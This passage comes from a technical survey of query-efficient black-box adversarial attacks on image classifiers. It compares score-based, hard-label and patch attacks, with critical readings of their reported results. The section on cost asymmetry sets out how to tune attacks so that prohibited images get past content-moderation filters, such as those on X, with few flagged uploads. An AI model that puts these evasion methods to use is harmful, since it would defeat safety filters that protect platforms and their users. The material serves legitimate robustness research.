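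In *PriSM*, Ntais and Avgerinos (2026) pair two kinds of surrogate information with two kinds of search. Their first method, SGSA, guides Square Attack with saliency maps, which show how strongly the surrogate's loss depends on each part of the image. It directs the squares to sensitive places at several scales. The second, TGEA, is an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines and mutates them, and retains the best. TGEA first evolves the population against the surrogate, without querying the victim model, so the population already reflects the shape of the surrogate's decision boundary when the attack on the victim begins.

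On MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, both methods used 30 to 60% fewer queries than baselines without a surrogate. SGSA used fewer queries than TGEA, but TGEA succeeded more often. SGSA improves one image step by step in the region that the surrogate points to, so it succeeds quickly if the region is right. TGEA covers more possibilities and is less likely to get stuck, but it has to query the model for a whole population of candidates.

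The 30 to 60% saving reflects the benefit of having any surrogate, since the baselines had none. Ntais and Avgerinos claim only that their method is competitive with other attacks that combine surrogates with queries. The saving also excludes the resources needed to train a surrogate, which *Superpixel Attack* (2025) describes as substantial, though an attacker may be able to download a suitable model instead.

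### Learning from earlier answers

An attacker without a surrogate can still make better use of the scores from earlier queries. Square Attack keeps only the best image so far and discards the result of every rejected square, although those results also contain information.

RIBA, the attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), stores the victim's response to every query and trains two small models on this data. A "critic" learns to predict the victim's response to a perturbation, and an "actor" learns to generate perturbations that the critic rates highly. The actor consists of an average and a spread for each colour value, from which the attacker draws random samples. After every query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times on their own computer. RIBA starts from scratch with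 each new image, so it requires no training in advance.

Krone and colleagues tested it on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that their ResNet-18 classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and two victim models, the convolutional Inception-v3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

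| Victim model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
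| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA beats Square Attack most clearly on the ResNet-18, but Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on that model and ran Square Attack with its published settings. On Inception-v3, Square Attack is better on every measure, though its advantage comes from easy images. On the 5% of images hardest for each attack, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. On the transformer, RIBA has a lower median but a much higher average. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes, designed for convolutional networks, work poorly on transformers, which would fit the rise in Square Attack's median from 31 to 102.

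RIBA can also send queries in groups, because it can generate the next candidate without waiting for the model's answer to the previous one. With groups of eight, the average number of calls to the ResNet-18 fell from 107 to 24. This saves waiting time, but the attack then sends an average of 192 images instead of 107, so a service that charges by the image would charge more.

Krone and colleagues also attacked 100 images on an adversarially trained WideResNet that ranked near the top of a public robustness leaderboard. With a budget of 8/255, RIBA fooled the model on only 18% of them. PGD did no better with full access to the weights, so the limit was probably the small number of adversarial examples within the budget rather than the lack of access.

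Bayesian optimisation also uses every score the model returns. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a statistical model to the scores to predict the slope of the loss in each direction, with an uncertainty. An earlier method chose the direction most likely to lower the loss, whereas GRAPE also factors in how steeply the loss is expected to fall. Suppose the estimated slope is −2 with an uncertainty of 1 in one direction and −0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.1 in another. The loss has a 97.7% chance of falling in either direction, but if it does, the expected slope is about −2.05 in the first and −0.21 in the second, so GRAPE picks the first. Suwandi and Yin report an average speed-up of 5.4 times over their baselines on adversarial attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues had judged earlier Bayesian attacks competitive only at low query counts.

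### Searching a smaller space

An attack needs fewer queries if it searches a small subspace that contains much of the gradient. Liu and colleagues learn such a subspace from a DenseNet-121 surrogate. They compute the surrogate's gradients on up to 9,000 images, weight them towards the pixels that matter most to its decisions, and use them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The attacker then draws random vectors in the compressed space and expands each one into a full-size direction to test on the victim model.

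The paper's only score-based test compares ordinary Bandits with a low-rank version. On a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species in the CUB-200 dataset, the low-rank version reduced the median size of the smallest successful change from 11.18 to 2.73 in the $L_2$ norm. On ImageNet, the median fell from 10.55 to 4.00. With a budget of 2, the bird classifier's accuracy was 94% under ordinary Bandits and 68% under the low-rank version.

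Liu and colleagues let each attack run until it had nearly stopped improving, so these figures show smaller changes, not fewer queries. The baseline, Bandits, may also have been weak. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it fooled a ResNet-50 on 93% of ImageNet images with an $L_2$ budget of 5, but the median change of 10.55 in Liu and colleagues' test means it would have failed on most images at that budget. The two tests attacked different models, so the difference may not be due to a fault in the test, but a comparison with Square Attack would have been more informative.

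The result also fits the low-rank theory less closely than it seems to. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the best flat subspace, the attack did about as well as it did with no subspace. The benefit seems to come from a curved set of directions that changes from place to place, whereas the proof describes a flat subspace around a single image.

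Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, search for adversarial images inside an image generator, Stable Diffusion. It is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in steps, and it works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. They add as much noise to the original photograph's latent as the last 5 of 20 steps would remove, then run those 5 steps. They adjust the latent before the first step and after each of the five, using up to 60 queries to the victim model each time. That makes at most 360 queries per image, or 720 when they allow 120 per adjustment.

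The latent attack was tested on 1,000 images against eleven ImageNet classifiers: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers. Their average accuracy was 89.4% without an attack. The strongest basic version of the attack, which estimates gradients from random directions, reduced it to 21.3% with 360 queries and 12.1% with 720. The best transfer-based attack in the comparison, APA-GC, reduced it to 17.7% without any queries, but that figure is an average over many surrogates, and a well-chosen one might do better. APA-GC also damaged the images more. Its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of reference photographs, was 72.0, compared with 59.6 for the latent attack with 720 queries and 57.8 for the untouched images.

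The attacker can make an extra query before each step to find the closest wrong label, then steer the diffusion model towards it. With 365 queries, this lowered accuracy to 14.6%, but the distance rose to 62.8.

Square-shaped changes lose their advantage when they are made in the latent instead of in pixels. Square Attack adapted to the latent left the victim with 37.7% accuracy with 360 queries, and SimBA left it with 79.6%. Methods that changed the whole latent at once did best, including the gradient estimators that Square Attack had beaten on pixels. This may be partly because a square in the latent does not line up with the victim's filters the way a square of pixels does.

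The 360-query attack took 10.3 seconds per image against a ResNet-50 and 11.2 seconds against a ViT-B/16 on an Nvidia L40 graphics card. Allowing 720 queries raised the ResNet-50 time only to 12.2 seconds, so the diffusion model probably takes up most of the time. The transfer-based attacks PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM were faster, taking about 0.1 seconds and 1.2 to 1.9 seconds respectively. They left average accuracies of 44.3% and 41.9% and caused more visible damage. The other diffusion-based attacks took between 18 and 117 seconds.

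Chen and colleagues limit how much the latent can change, but not how much the pixels can. They report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 23.25 decibels for the 360-query version, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17.5 levels per colour value and an $L_2$ change of about 27. An $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 would not allow an error that large, although some of it comes from passing the photograph through the diffusion model. They did not run Square Attack on pixels. In its original tests, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries to fool a ResNet-50 on essentially every image, with changes of at most 13 levels, whereas the latent attack left a ResNet-50 with 21.1% accuracy after 360 queries. The diffusion model makes the changes look like natural texture, but it does not save queries.

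### From exact scores to real services

The experiments are good evidence about which attack needs fewer queries under the same conditions, and some of the results have been closely reproduced. Krone and colleagues, who were promoting a competing attack, measured an average of 221 queries for Square Attack on Inception-v3, compared with 197 in the original paper. But in all these tests the researchers ran the victim model themselves, it returned every score at full precision, and nobody monitored it for suspicious queries. A commercial service may round its scores, return only a few of them or add noise, sometimes as a deliberate defence.

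Rounding hinders an attacker most at the start, when the model is still confident. If a square reduces the correct label's score from 0.9984 to 0.9971, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times, and Square Attack discards the square because the returned score has not fallen. Its large changes still have some chance of changing the rounded score, while the small changes used to estimate a gradient mostly produce a difference of zero.

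RIBA depends heavily on small differences in probability because its reward uses logarithms. A wrong label that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002 adds as much to the reward as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2. When Krone and colleagues removed the logarithm, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579. If the model returned only two decimals, 0.0001 and 0.0002 would both appear as 0.00, which has no logarithm.

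Truncated scores are a lesser problem for untargeted attacks. The margin needs only the correct label and its closest rival, so the top two scores are enough until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the chosen label usually starts far down the list, and the attacker gets no signal until it appears. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) avoids this by starting, like a hard-label attack, from an image that already has the wanted label. The attacker takes the direction of each step from a set of surrogates, where an earlier method spent 100 queries on estimating it. (The method is called PRISM but has no connection with the 2026 PriSM.)

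When scores are noisy, a single comparison is unreliable. Suppose two images differ by 0.01 in their true scores and each answer carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. One query per image puts them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. To get the order right 95% of the time, the attacker has to average about 22 queries per image. Square Attack has a further difficulty because it compares each new image with the best score so far. If noise made that score look better than it was, the attack can reject later images that are actually better. GRAPE includes noise in its statistical model, so a single misleading score affects it less. Averaging works with any attack if the noise is new for each query, but it requires sending the same image repeatedly, which a stateful defence can easily detect.

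## Experiments where the model returns only a label

A label changes only at the decision boundary, so hard-label attacks search along that boundary for the point closest to the original image.

### One complete attack

An attack that limits the Euclidean size of the change usually follows these steps:

1. The attacker finds any image that the victim model misclassifies. In an untargeted attack this can be random noise or a photograph of something else. In a targeted attack it is a photograph of the target class.
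2. The attacker blends this starting image with the original and uses binary search to find the blend at which the label changes.
3. The attacker makes many small random changes to the image at that boundary point and queries each result. Adding up the changes that gave a wrong label and subtracting those that gave the correct one produces a direction that leads away from the correct label.
4. The attacker moves a short way in that direction and runs a new binary search towards the original, which usually ends at a closer boundary point. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the change fits the perturbation budget or the queries run out.

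Suppose the label changes when the blend contains 30% of the starting image. The attacker queries a 50% blend and gets a wrong label, so the boundary lies between 0 and 50%. A 25% blend gets the correct label, which narrows the range to 25 to 50%. A 37.5% blend gets a wrong label, which narrows it to 25 to 37.5%. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it by a factor of 1,024. If the two images are 60 apart in the $L_2$ norm, the attacker has then located the boundary to within 0.06.

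Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) did not have the third step. It took random steps along the boundary and kept those that brought the image closer to the original. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that Boundary Attack needs more than 100,000 queries for an ImageNet photograph, and that later attacks reduced this by one to three orders of magnitude.

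HopSkipJump (2020) follows all four steps and remains a common baseline. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against the network Inception-v4. The average $L_2$ change was 75.4 after 1,000 queries, 20.6 after 5,000 and 11.6 after 10,000. They count an attack as successful when the change is below 16.4, a typical shift of about 8 levels per colour value.

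### The distance along a ray

Ray search describes the same problem as a choice of direction. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $R(v)$ be the distance from the original image $x$ to the nearest misclassified image in that direction:

$$R(v) = \min\{\, r > 0 : f(x + r v) \ne y \,\}$$

The attacker looks for the direction $v$ with the smallest distance $R(v)$. The label changes abruptly, but $R(v)$ usually changes gradually as $v$ turns, so the attacker can estimate its slope and adjust $v$ to reduce it.

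Computing each value of $R(v)$ takes a binary search, and OPT, the 2019 attack that introduced this approach, needed one for every random direction it tried. Its successor, Sign-OPT, checks only whether the boundary is closer in a new direction than in the current one, which takes a single query. For example, if the boundary is 12 away in the current direction, the attacker queries the image 12 away in a slightly different direction. A wrong label means that the boundary in the new direction is within 12. A correct label normally means that it is farther away, although the ray may have passed through a thin misclassified region and out again.

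Sign-OPT repeats this test for about 200 random directions and adds them up, with a plus or minus sign according to the answer. Ma and colleagues derive how well the result matches the true gradient of $R$. With $q$ random directions in an image of $d$ colour values, the expected squared cosine is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right)$$

Measuring every slope exactly would give $q/d$, so using only signs loses about 36% when $q$ is large. Ma and colleagues call this loss of accuracy significant, but it is worth accepting. With 1,000 queries, Sign-OPT can test 1,000 directions and reach $637/d$, while an attacker who uses ten queries to measure each slope can test only 100 directions and reach $100/d$.

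Either way, the estimate is poor for a large image. At 299 by 299 pixels, 200 signs give a typical cosine of 0.02.

### Adding a surrogate's gradient

To use a surrogate model in ray search, the attacker needs the gradient of the surrogate's $R(v)$, but cannot compute it directly because each value comes from a binary search. Ma and colleagues instead find the distance to the surrogate's boundary in the current direction and hold it fixed. They then compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin, the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, with respect to the direction. Turning towards a lower margin brings the surrogate's boundary closer, and they prove that the margin's gradient is proportional to the gradient of $R$ on the surrogate.

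The remaining difficulty is how much weight to give the surrogate. Their simpler method, Prior-Sign-OPT, spends one query on the sign of the surrogate's direction and adds it to the random ones with equal weight. Even a perfect direction would then be lost in the crowd: mixed with 199 random directions, it gives an estimate with a cosine of only 0.07. Prior-OPT uses a binary search to measure the actual slope in the surrogate's direction. It combines the random directions into one by their signs, measures the slope in that direction too, and weights the two accordingly. If the surrogate's direction has squared cosine $D$ with the true gradient and there are $q$ random directions, the expected squared cosine becomes

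$$D + \frac{1-D}{d-1}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right)$$

For a 299 by 299 image with 200 random directions, a surrogate direction with a cosine of only 0.1 raises the squared cosine about 22-fold, from 0.0005 to 0.0105. The extra binary searches take a few dozen queries per step.

This result assumes that the distance varies smoothly with the direction and that every measured sign and slope is accurate. It covers a single gradient estimate, not a whole attack. The experiments measure how small the change to the input is after a given number of queries, which shows whether the method helps but does not test the formula.

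Using surrogate models helps a great deal in untargeted attacks. After 5,000 queries against Inception-v4, the average change was 18.3 with Sign-OPT, 5.7 with Prior-OPT and one surrogate, and 3.9 with two surrogates. However, the choice of surrogate matters. Against a vision transformer, Prior-OPT with only the convolutional ResNet-50 as its surrogate had a change of 5.2 after 10,000 queries, slightly worse than 4.6 with Sign-OPT. Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, which has a transformer design, reduced the change to 3.6.

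Prior-OPT also did worse than Sign-OPT in long targeted attacks on Inception-v4. After 20,000 queries, the average change was 19.8 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate, 16.3 for Sign-OPT and 11.7 for Prior-Sign-OPT. One likely reason is that a direction leading to the target class on the victim may lead to a different class on the surrogate. The attacker then has to compute the surrogate's gradient for a substitute class, and that gradient may point the wrong way.

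### Adding momentum

Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT base each step on the latest gradient estimate alone. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds Nesterov momentum in an attack called ARS-OPT, which keeps a second direction that accumulates past steps. At each step, ARS-OPT mixes this with the current direction to get a "lookahead" direction, estimates the gradient there, and uses the estimate to update both directions. PARS-OPT is the version that uses surrogate models.

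Xu and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the distance found and the smallest possible distance shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Their rate for Sign-OPT is $(\ln T)/T$. Increasing $T$ from 100 to 1,000 would make the first bound 100 times smaller and the second about 7 times smaller. But at 200 directions per step, a budget of 10,000 queries allows fewer than 50 steps.

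The proof covers an idealised version of the attack and assumes that the distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction vector. Convexity cannot hold exactly, because it would make the boundary equally far away in every direction. The distance depends only on the vector's direction, not its length, and it is bounded because images are. A convex function that is bounded along an entire straight line is constant on that line. The theorem is better read as a reason to try momentum than as a prediction about neural networks. The experiments do not test the convergence rate, since they report distances at fixed query budgets and nobody knows the smallest possible distance for a real image.

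The following averages are for Inception-v4 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ARS-OPT-S and QEBA, a 2020 attack, both draw their random directions from a space with far fewer dimensions than the image.

| Attack | Help used | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
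| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | Two surrogates | 37.10 | 4.20 | 10.77 |
| Prior-OPT | Two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT | Two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |
| QEBA | Smaller space | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |

Momentum on its own made little difference to untargeted attacks here. ARS-OPT was slightly ahead of Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries and slightly behind from 4,000 onwards. Momentum helped more in targeted attacks and against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In untargeted attacks on CLIP, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images after 10,000 queries, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT.

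Reducing the number of dimensions had a larger effect. ARS-OPT-S searches 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203, which cut the size of the change in untargeted attacks from 9.30 to 3.92 at 10,000 queries without a surrogate. QEBA did better still in the untargeted tests at every budget Xu and colleagues report. Their claim to outperform 13 earlier attacks therefore depends on using one version of their method, PARS-OPT, for untargeted attacks and another, ARS-OPT-S, for targeted ones.

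### Attacks with fewer than 100 queries

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, attackers can save queries by choosing only a sign for each colour value, as Square Attack does. RayS, from 2020, starts by moving every value up. It then reverses the signs in one half of the image, then the other, then in quarters and smaller blocks, and keeps each reversal that brings the decision boundary closer. ADBA, a later variant, compares pairs of reversals to avoid some of the binary searches for the boundary.

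*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting direction and the choice of blocks. Its attack, DPAttack, splits the original image into small squares and uses the discrete cosine transform to break each square into coarse and fine patterns. It adds random noise to each pattern in proportion to how much that pattern varies across the image, converts the result back into pixels, and keeps only the sign of each pixel's change. These steps require no queries. On a ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 20 levels away in this direction, compared with 93 for Gaussian noise and 132 for the RayS starting direction.

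The noise produces runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. DPAttack flips the signs of whole runs or groups of runs, whereas RayS divides the image into equal blocks that can split a run. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels, an ImageNet photograph has about 11,000 runs, compared with 150,528 separate values.

The main tests used 200 images per setting. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, or about 13 levels, the success rates on the ResNet-50 were:

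| Queries allowed | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for the version that uses about 15 of its queries to choose the size of the squares. A version with a fixed size did better under 20 queries, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues picked that size for its success rate across the query budgets. The advantage almost disappears with more queries, and at 1,000 the difference from ADBA is eight images. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45.0%.

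DPAttack needed an average of 180 queries and a median of 39, with 5,000 allowed. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack, which has access to every score, averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 with the same $\epsilon$. The comparison is rough because the images and possibly the model weights differed, but it suggests that an untargeted attacker needs only two or three times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

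Liu, Zhang and colleagues support the design with several theorems. They prove that RayS approaches the sign of the true gradient as long as its accumulated errors in choosing blocks stay small. They also prove that DPAttack's starting direction agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance. This second proof assumes that the victim is more sensitive to the patterns that vary most in the image, or at least that a stand-in for its gradient is, with a limited error between the stand-in and the true gradient. Their measurements support this assumption for some models, but not for the brightness channel of the ResNet-50, where the correlation was only 0.03. They also found that models are much more sensitive to brightness than to colour. The starting direction still worked very well on the ResNet-50, so the theorem probably does not fully explain its success.

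A further pair of theorems compares reversing runs with reversing equal blocks. They assume that the true gradient's signs form connected regions and that the starting direction already agrees with them slightly. The experiments measured the quantity in these theorems, the cosine between the search direction and the true gradient sign. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, it rose faster when the attack reversed runs. But among the largest 2% of gradient values, the regions of equal sign were only about one pixel wide in convolutional networks and two in transformers. A run contains about 14 values on average, so it often includes values that should move in opposite directions, and reversing the whole run cannot correct them all. The attack can still succeed because it does not need every sign to be right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that getting the signs right for the top 20 to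 30% of gradient values is enough to fool models more than 70% of the time.

### Finding a start for a targeted attack

A targeted attack with HopSkipJump can start from a photograph of the target class, but a search over signs cannot, because it has to move every colour value by the same amount. The resulting image may not receive the target label at any distance. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the signs of the difference between an original image and a photograph of the target class, then checked 200 distances in that direction. On ImageNet, only 10.1% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 0.5% when the photograph came from some other class.

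GuidedRay therefore tries many directions. To get each one, it adds noise to the target photograph, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours, then takes the signs of the difference between the altered photograph and the original. It tests each direction with one query, at the same Euclidean distance from the original as the altered photograph. If the model returns the target label, GuidedRay finds the boundary by binary search and continues with the block reversals of RayS. Otherwise, it discards the direction, even though another distance might have worked.

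Variety matters because similar directions tend to fail together. In a test on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions. At least one direction worked in 73% of the least varied sets and 98% of the most varied, although the share of individual directions that worked was nearly the same (38% and 40%).

GuidedRay has no convergence theorem, so the case for it rests on experiments with 1,000 images per dataset and 5,000 queries per image.

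| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Best earlier attack | GuidedRay, one target photograph | GuidedRay, more photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 69.5% (Bounce) | 81.0% | 91.1% (10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 26.1% (Bounce) | 30.4% | 49.1% (50) |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 35.5% (HopSkipJump) | 40.2% | 77.4% (30) |

The budget for ImageNet is 51 levels out of 255, which is plainly visible and about four times the usual limit for untargeted tests. Even so, most attacks with a single photograph failed. In a separate test with 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working start for 42.0% of the ImageNet images, only slightly more than the 40.2% on which the whole attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. At this budget, finding a working start is nearly the whole task, which explains why extra photographs help so much.

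Yuan and colleagues report two figures for the starting phase that are hard to reconcile. On ImageNet, 47.2% of directions passed the one-query test, but the check of 200 distances found the target class in only 10.1%. A test at one distance should not succeed more often than a search over many. With a 47.2% pass rate, the attack would also need only about two queries to find a start, but it averaged 6,264, counting failures as 10,000. One possible cause is that the 200-distance check kept colour values within the valid range, a limit absent from the formula for the one-query test.

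GuidedRay's advantage over earlier attacks is smaller for untargeted attacks. On ImageNet with $\epsilon = 0.03$, it succeeded on 93.9% of images and RayS on 93.4%. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the targeted attacks. On two defended CIFAR-10 models, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images and the other attacks on at most 1.3%. Yuan and colleagues left out attacks that use surrogates, so their results do not show whether GuidedRay beats Prior-OPT or PARS-OPT.

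### When some queries cost more than others

These experiments count every query equally, but some queries may be riskier than others for someone attacking a content-moderation system. Suppose an attacker alters a prohibited picture to get it past an automatic filter. Each time the filter recognises a trial version, it flags the upload, which may lead to a human review or a suspended account. A version that gets through has no such consequence. An attack that uses fewer queries in total can therefore be riskier if more of them are flagged.

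Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) found in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that more than half the queries of existing hard-label attacks were flagged. Binary search is one cause, because about half its midpoints fall on the flagged side of the boundary. They replaced it with a search that starts at an image the filter accepts and moves towards the original in small steps, so it can stop at the first flagged query. Their "stealthy" attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

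The small steps add many unflagged queries. Salmani and colleagues estimate that stealthy HopSkipJump makes about a million for every 100 flagged ones. Their example is the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after roughly 5 to 10 violations. If X suspends accounts after 10 violations, an ordinary attack loses its account after about 20 posts. The stealthy attack's 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but its million unflagged queries would need about 400 more if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit.

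They therefore minimise a weighted total, in which $c$ is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one:

$$\text{total cost} = c \cdot N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{unflagged}}$$

Let $c$ be the number of unflagged queries that one flagged query is equivalent to. Ordinary attacks are designed as if $c = 1$, and stealthy attacks as if $c$ were infinite. In the example of X, a flagged query uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged one uses up 1/2,400, so $c$ is 240.

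Their replacement for binary search, Asymmetric Search, tests a point that lies $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the accepted image to the flagged one. With $c = 1$ this is the midpoint. With $c = 9$ it is a tenth of the way. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, that query has a 10% chance of being flagged. To narrow the interval about a thousandfold with $c = 9$, binary search takes 10 queries, 5 of them flagged on average, at a total cost of 50. Asymmetric Search takes about 21 queries, about 2 of them flagged, at a total cost of about 38.

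Salmani and colleagues prove that the expected cost grows more slowly with $c$ than it does for binary search, by a factor on the order of $\log(c+1)$. At $c = 1{,}000$, they found that binary search cost about 2.5 times as much. The proof assumes the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere on the path between the two images, which is reasonable for the first search. But later searches start from an image already near the boundary, so the crossing is more likely to be close to the accepted end, and queries near that end would be flagged more often than the calculation assumes.

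The random changes that HopSkipJump uses to estimate a direction have the same problem, because about half of those made at a boundary point are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues avoid this by switching to an OPT-style estimate, which is less efficient. Salmani and colleagues keep the HopSkipJump estimate but move the centre of the random changes a short distance into the accepted region, so fewer queries are flagged. The size of this shift depends on $c$. To compensate for having fewer flagged answers, they give each one more weight in the estimate.

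Both modifications can be added to existing attacks, including HopSkipJump. Salmani and colleagues tested them on ImageNet with convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, and report a lower total cost than ordinary and stealthy attacks across a range of values of $c$, including infinity. In the version published in 2026, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, they report image changes up to 40% smaller in some settings.

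The cost formula simplifies the real penalties by weighting every flagged query equally, whereas a platform may ignore nine violations and suspend the account at the tenth. An outsider also has to guess $c$, since platforms rarely publish exactly when they review or suspend an account. Unflagged queries carry some risk too, because a stateful defence may still detect them.

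## Experiments that change only part of the image

Most score-based and hard-label attacks are allowed to change every pixel, but real attackers often control only part of the model's input. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* mentions physical stickers, and banner advertisements that appear in the screenshots of an AI agent operating a computer. These attackers can usually make visible changes, because an image containing a sticker or an advertisement does not have to look unaltered.

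Other researchers limit the region they change to reduce the number of queries. A rectangle of fixed size can be described with six numbers (two for its position, one for its angle and three for its colour), whereas a full 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values. An attack that searches region by region may still change the whole image, so its success is weak evidence that an attacker who controls only one corner would succeed.

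### Masks and regions

Let $M$ be a mask, a grid with a 1 at each pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. A patch $p$ replaces whatever the mask covers:

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

*CDUPatch* (2025) uses this formula against detectors that combine ordinary and infrared cameras. The formula limits the area of the change but not its strength. The alternative is to add noise $N$ inside the mask, $x' = x + M \odot N$, usually with a limit on how much each pixel can change as well.

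The mask can cover one contiguous patch or many scattered pixels. It can also depend on the image's content, covering segments of similar colour or concentrating on areas where surrogate models are sensitive. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, 2% is about 1,004 pixels, equivalent to a square about 32 pixels wide.

A patch's position affects its success, as does its content. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) collects more than 100 million predictions for patches in different places. Choosing the location with an off-the-shelf segmentation model, which needs no gradients, raised the success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement.

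Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, ran white-box attacks on Inception-v3 with 50 images, using masks to confine the noise to a central region and allowing 250 iterations. PGD succeeded on every image without a mask, but on only 36% with the smallest mask, and it needed nearly 24 times as many iterations. The success rate of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, fell only from 82% to 72%. These results show that a smaller region makes the problem harder, but they don't measure how many queries a black-box attacker would need.

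The smallest mask probably covered about 6% of the image, not the 25% that Reddy and Gujral report. FGSM changes every pixel inside a mask by the same amount, and its average change over the image fell by 94%, which suggests a mask with a quarter of the image's width and height. The range of the PGD noise also nearly quadrupled, although the stated step and budget should have allowed it to double at most.

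### Patch-RS and IMPACT

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapts Square Attack's random search to change only a limited part of the image. Like Square Attack, it needs the target model's scores but no surrogate model. One version changes scattered pixels, another a patch and a third a frame around the edge of the image. For 224 by 224 images, the paper reports very high untargeted success rates with 20 by 20 pixel patches (0.8% of the image) and with frames two pixels wide (3.5%).

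They also report that the scattered-pixel version outperformed every white-box attack they compared it with. One likely reason is that white-box attacks rely on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, while an attack on a few pixels has to change each one a lot.

The patch version, Patch-RS, has become a standard baseline. It searches for both the best location and the best content for a single patch.

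Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *IMPACT* that an attacker should choose the shape, location, number and content of the patches together. Their attack first searches a compact encoding of the mask and its content using differential evolution, which creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. A second evolutionary search then refines the content alone. The attack also merges nearby regions into contiguous, irregular patches intended to make physical use practical.

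Differential evolution can also work without scores. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) introduces DevoPatch, which uses only the victim model's predicted label and limits its search to integers to keep the space small.

### STROKE

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, replace these patches with thin rectangles of a single colour, which look like scratches or pen marks. In the main untargeted tests at 2% coverage, each stroke was 24 pixels long and 2 wide. The attack needs the victim model's scores and has two phases:

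1. In the add phase, the attacker draws a random stroke on the image and queries the result, 25 times in all, each time with a different stroke. The stroke that leaves the correct label with the lowest score stays, even if it is worse than no stroke at all. The attacker adds further strokes in the same way until they cover enough of the image or reach a maximum number.
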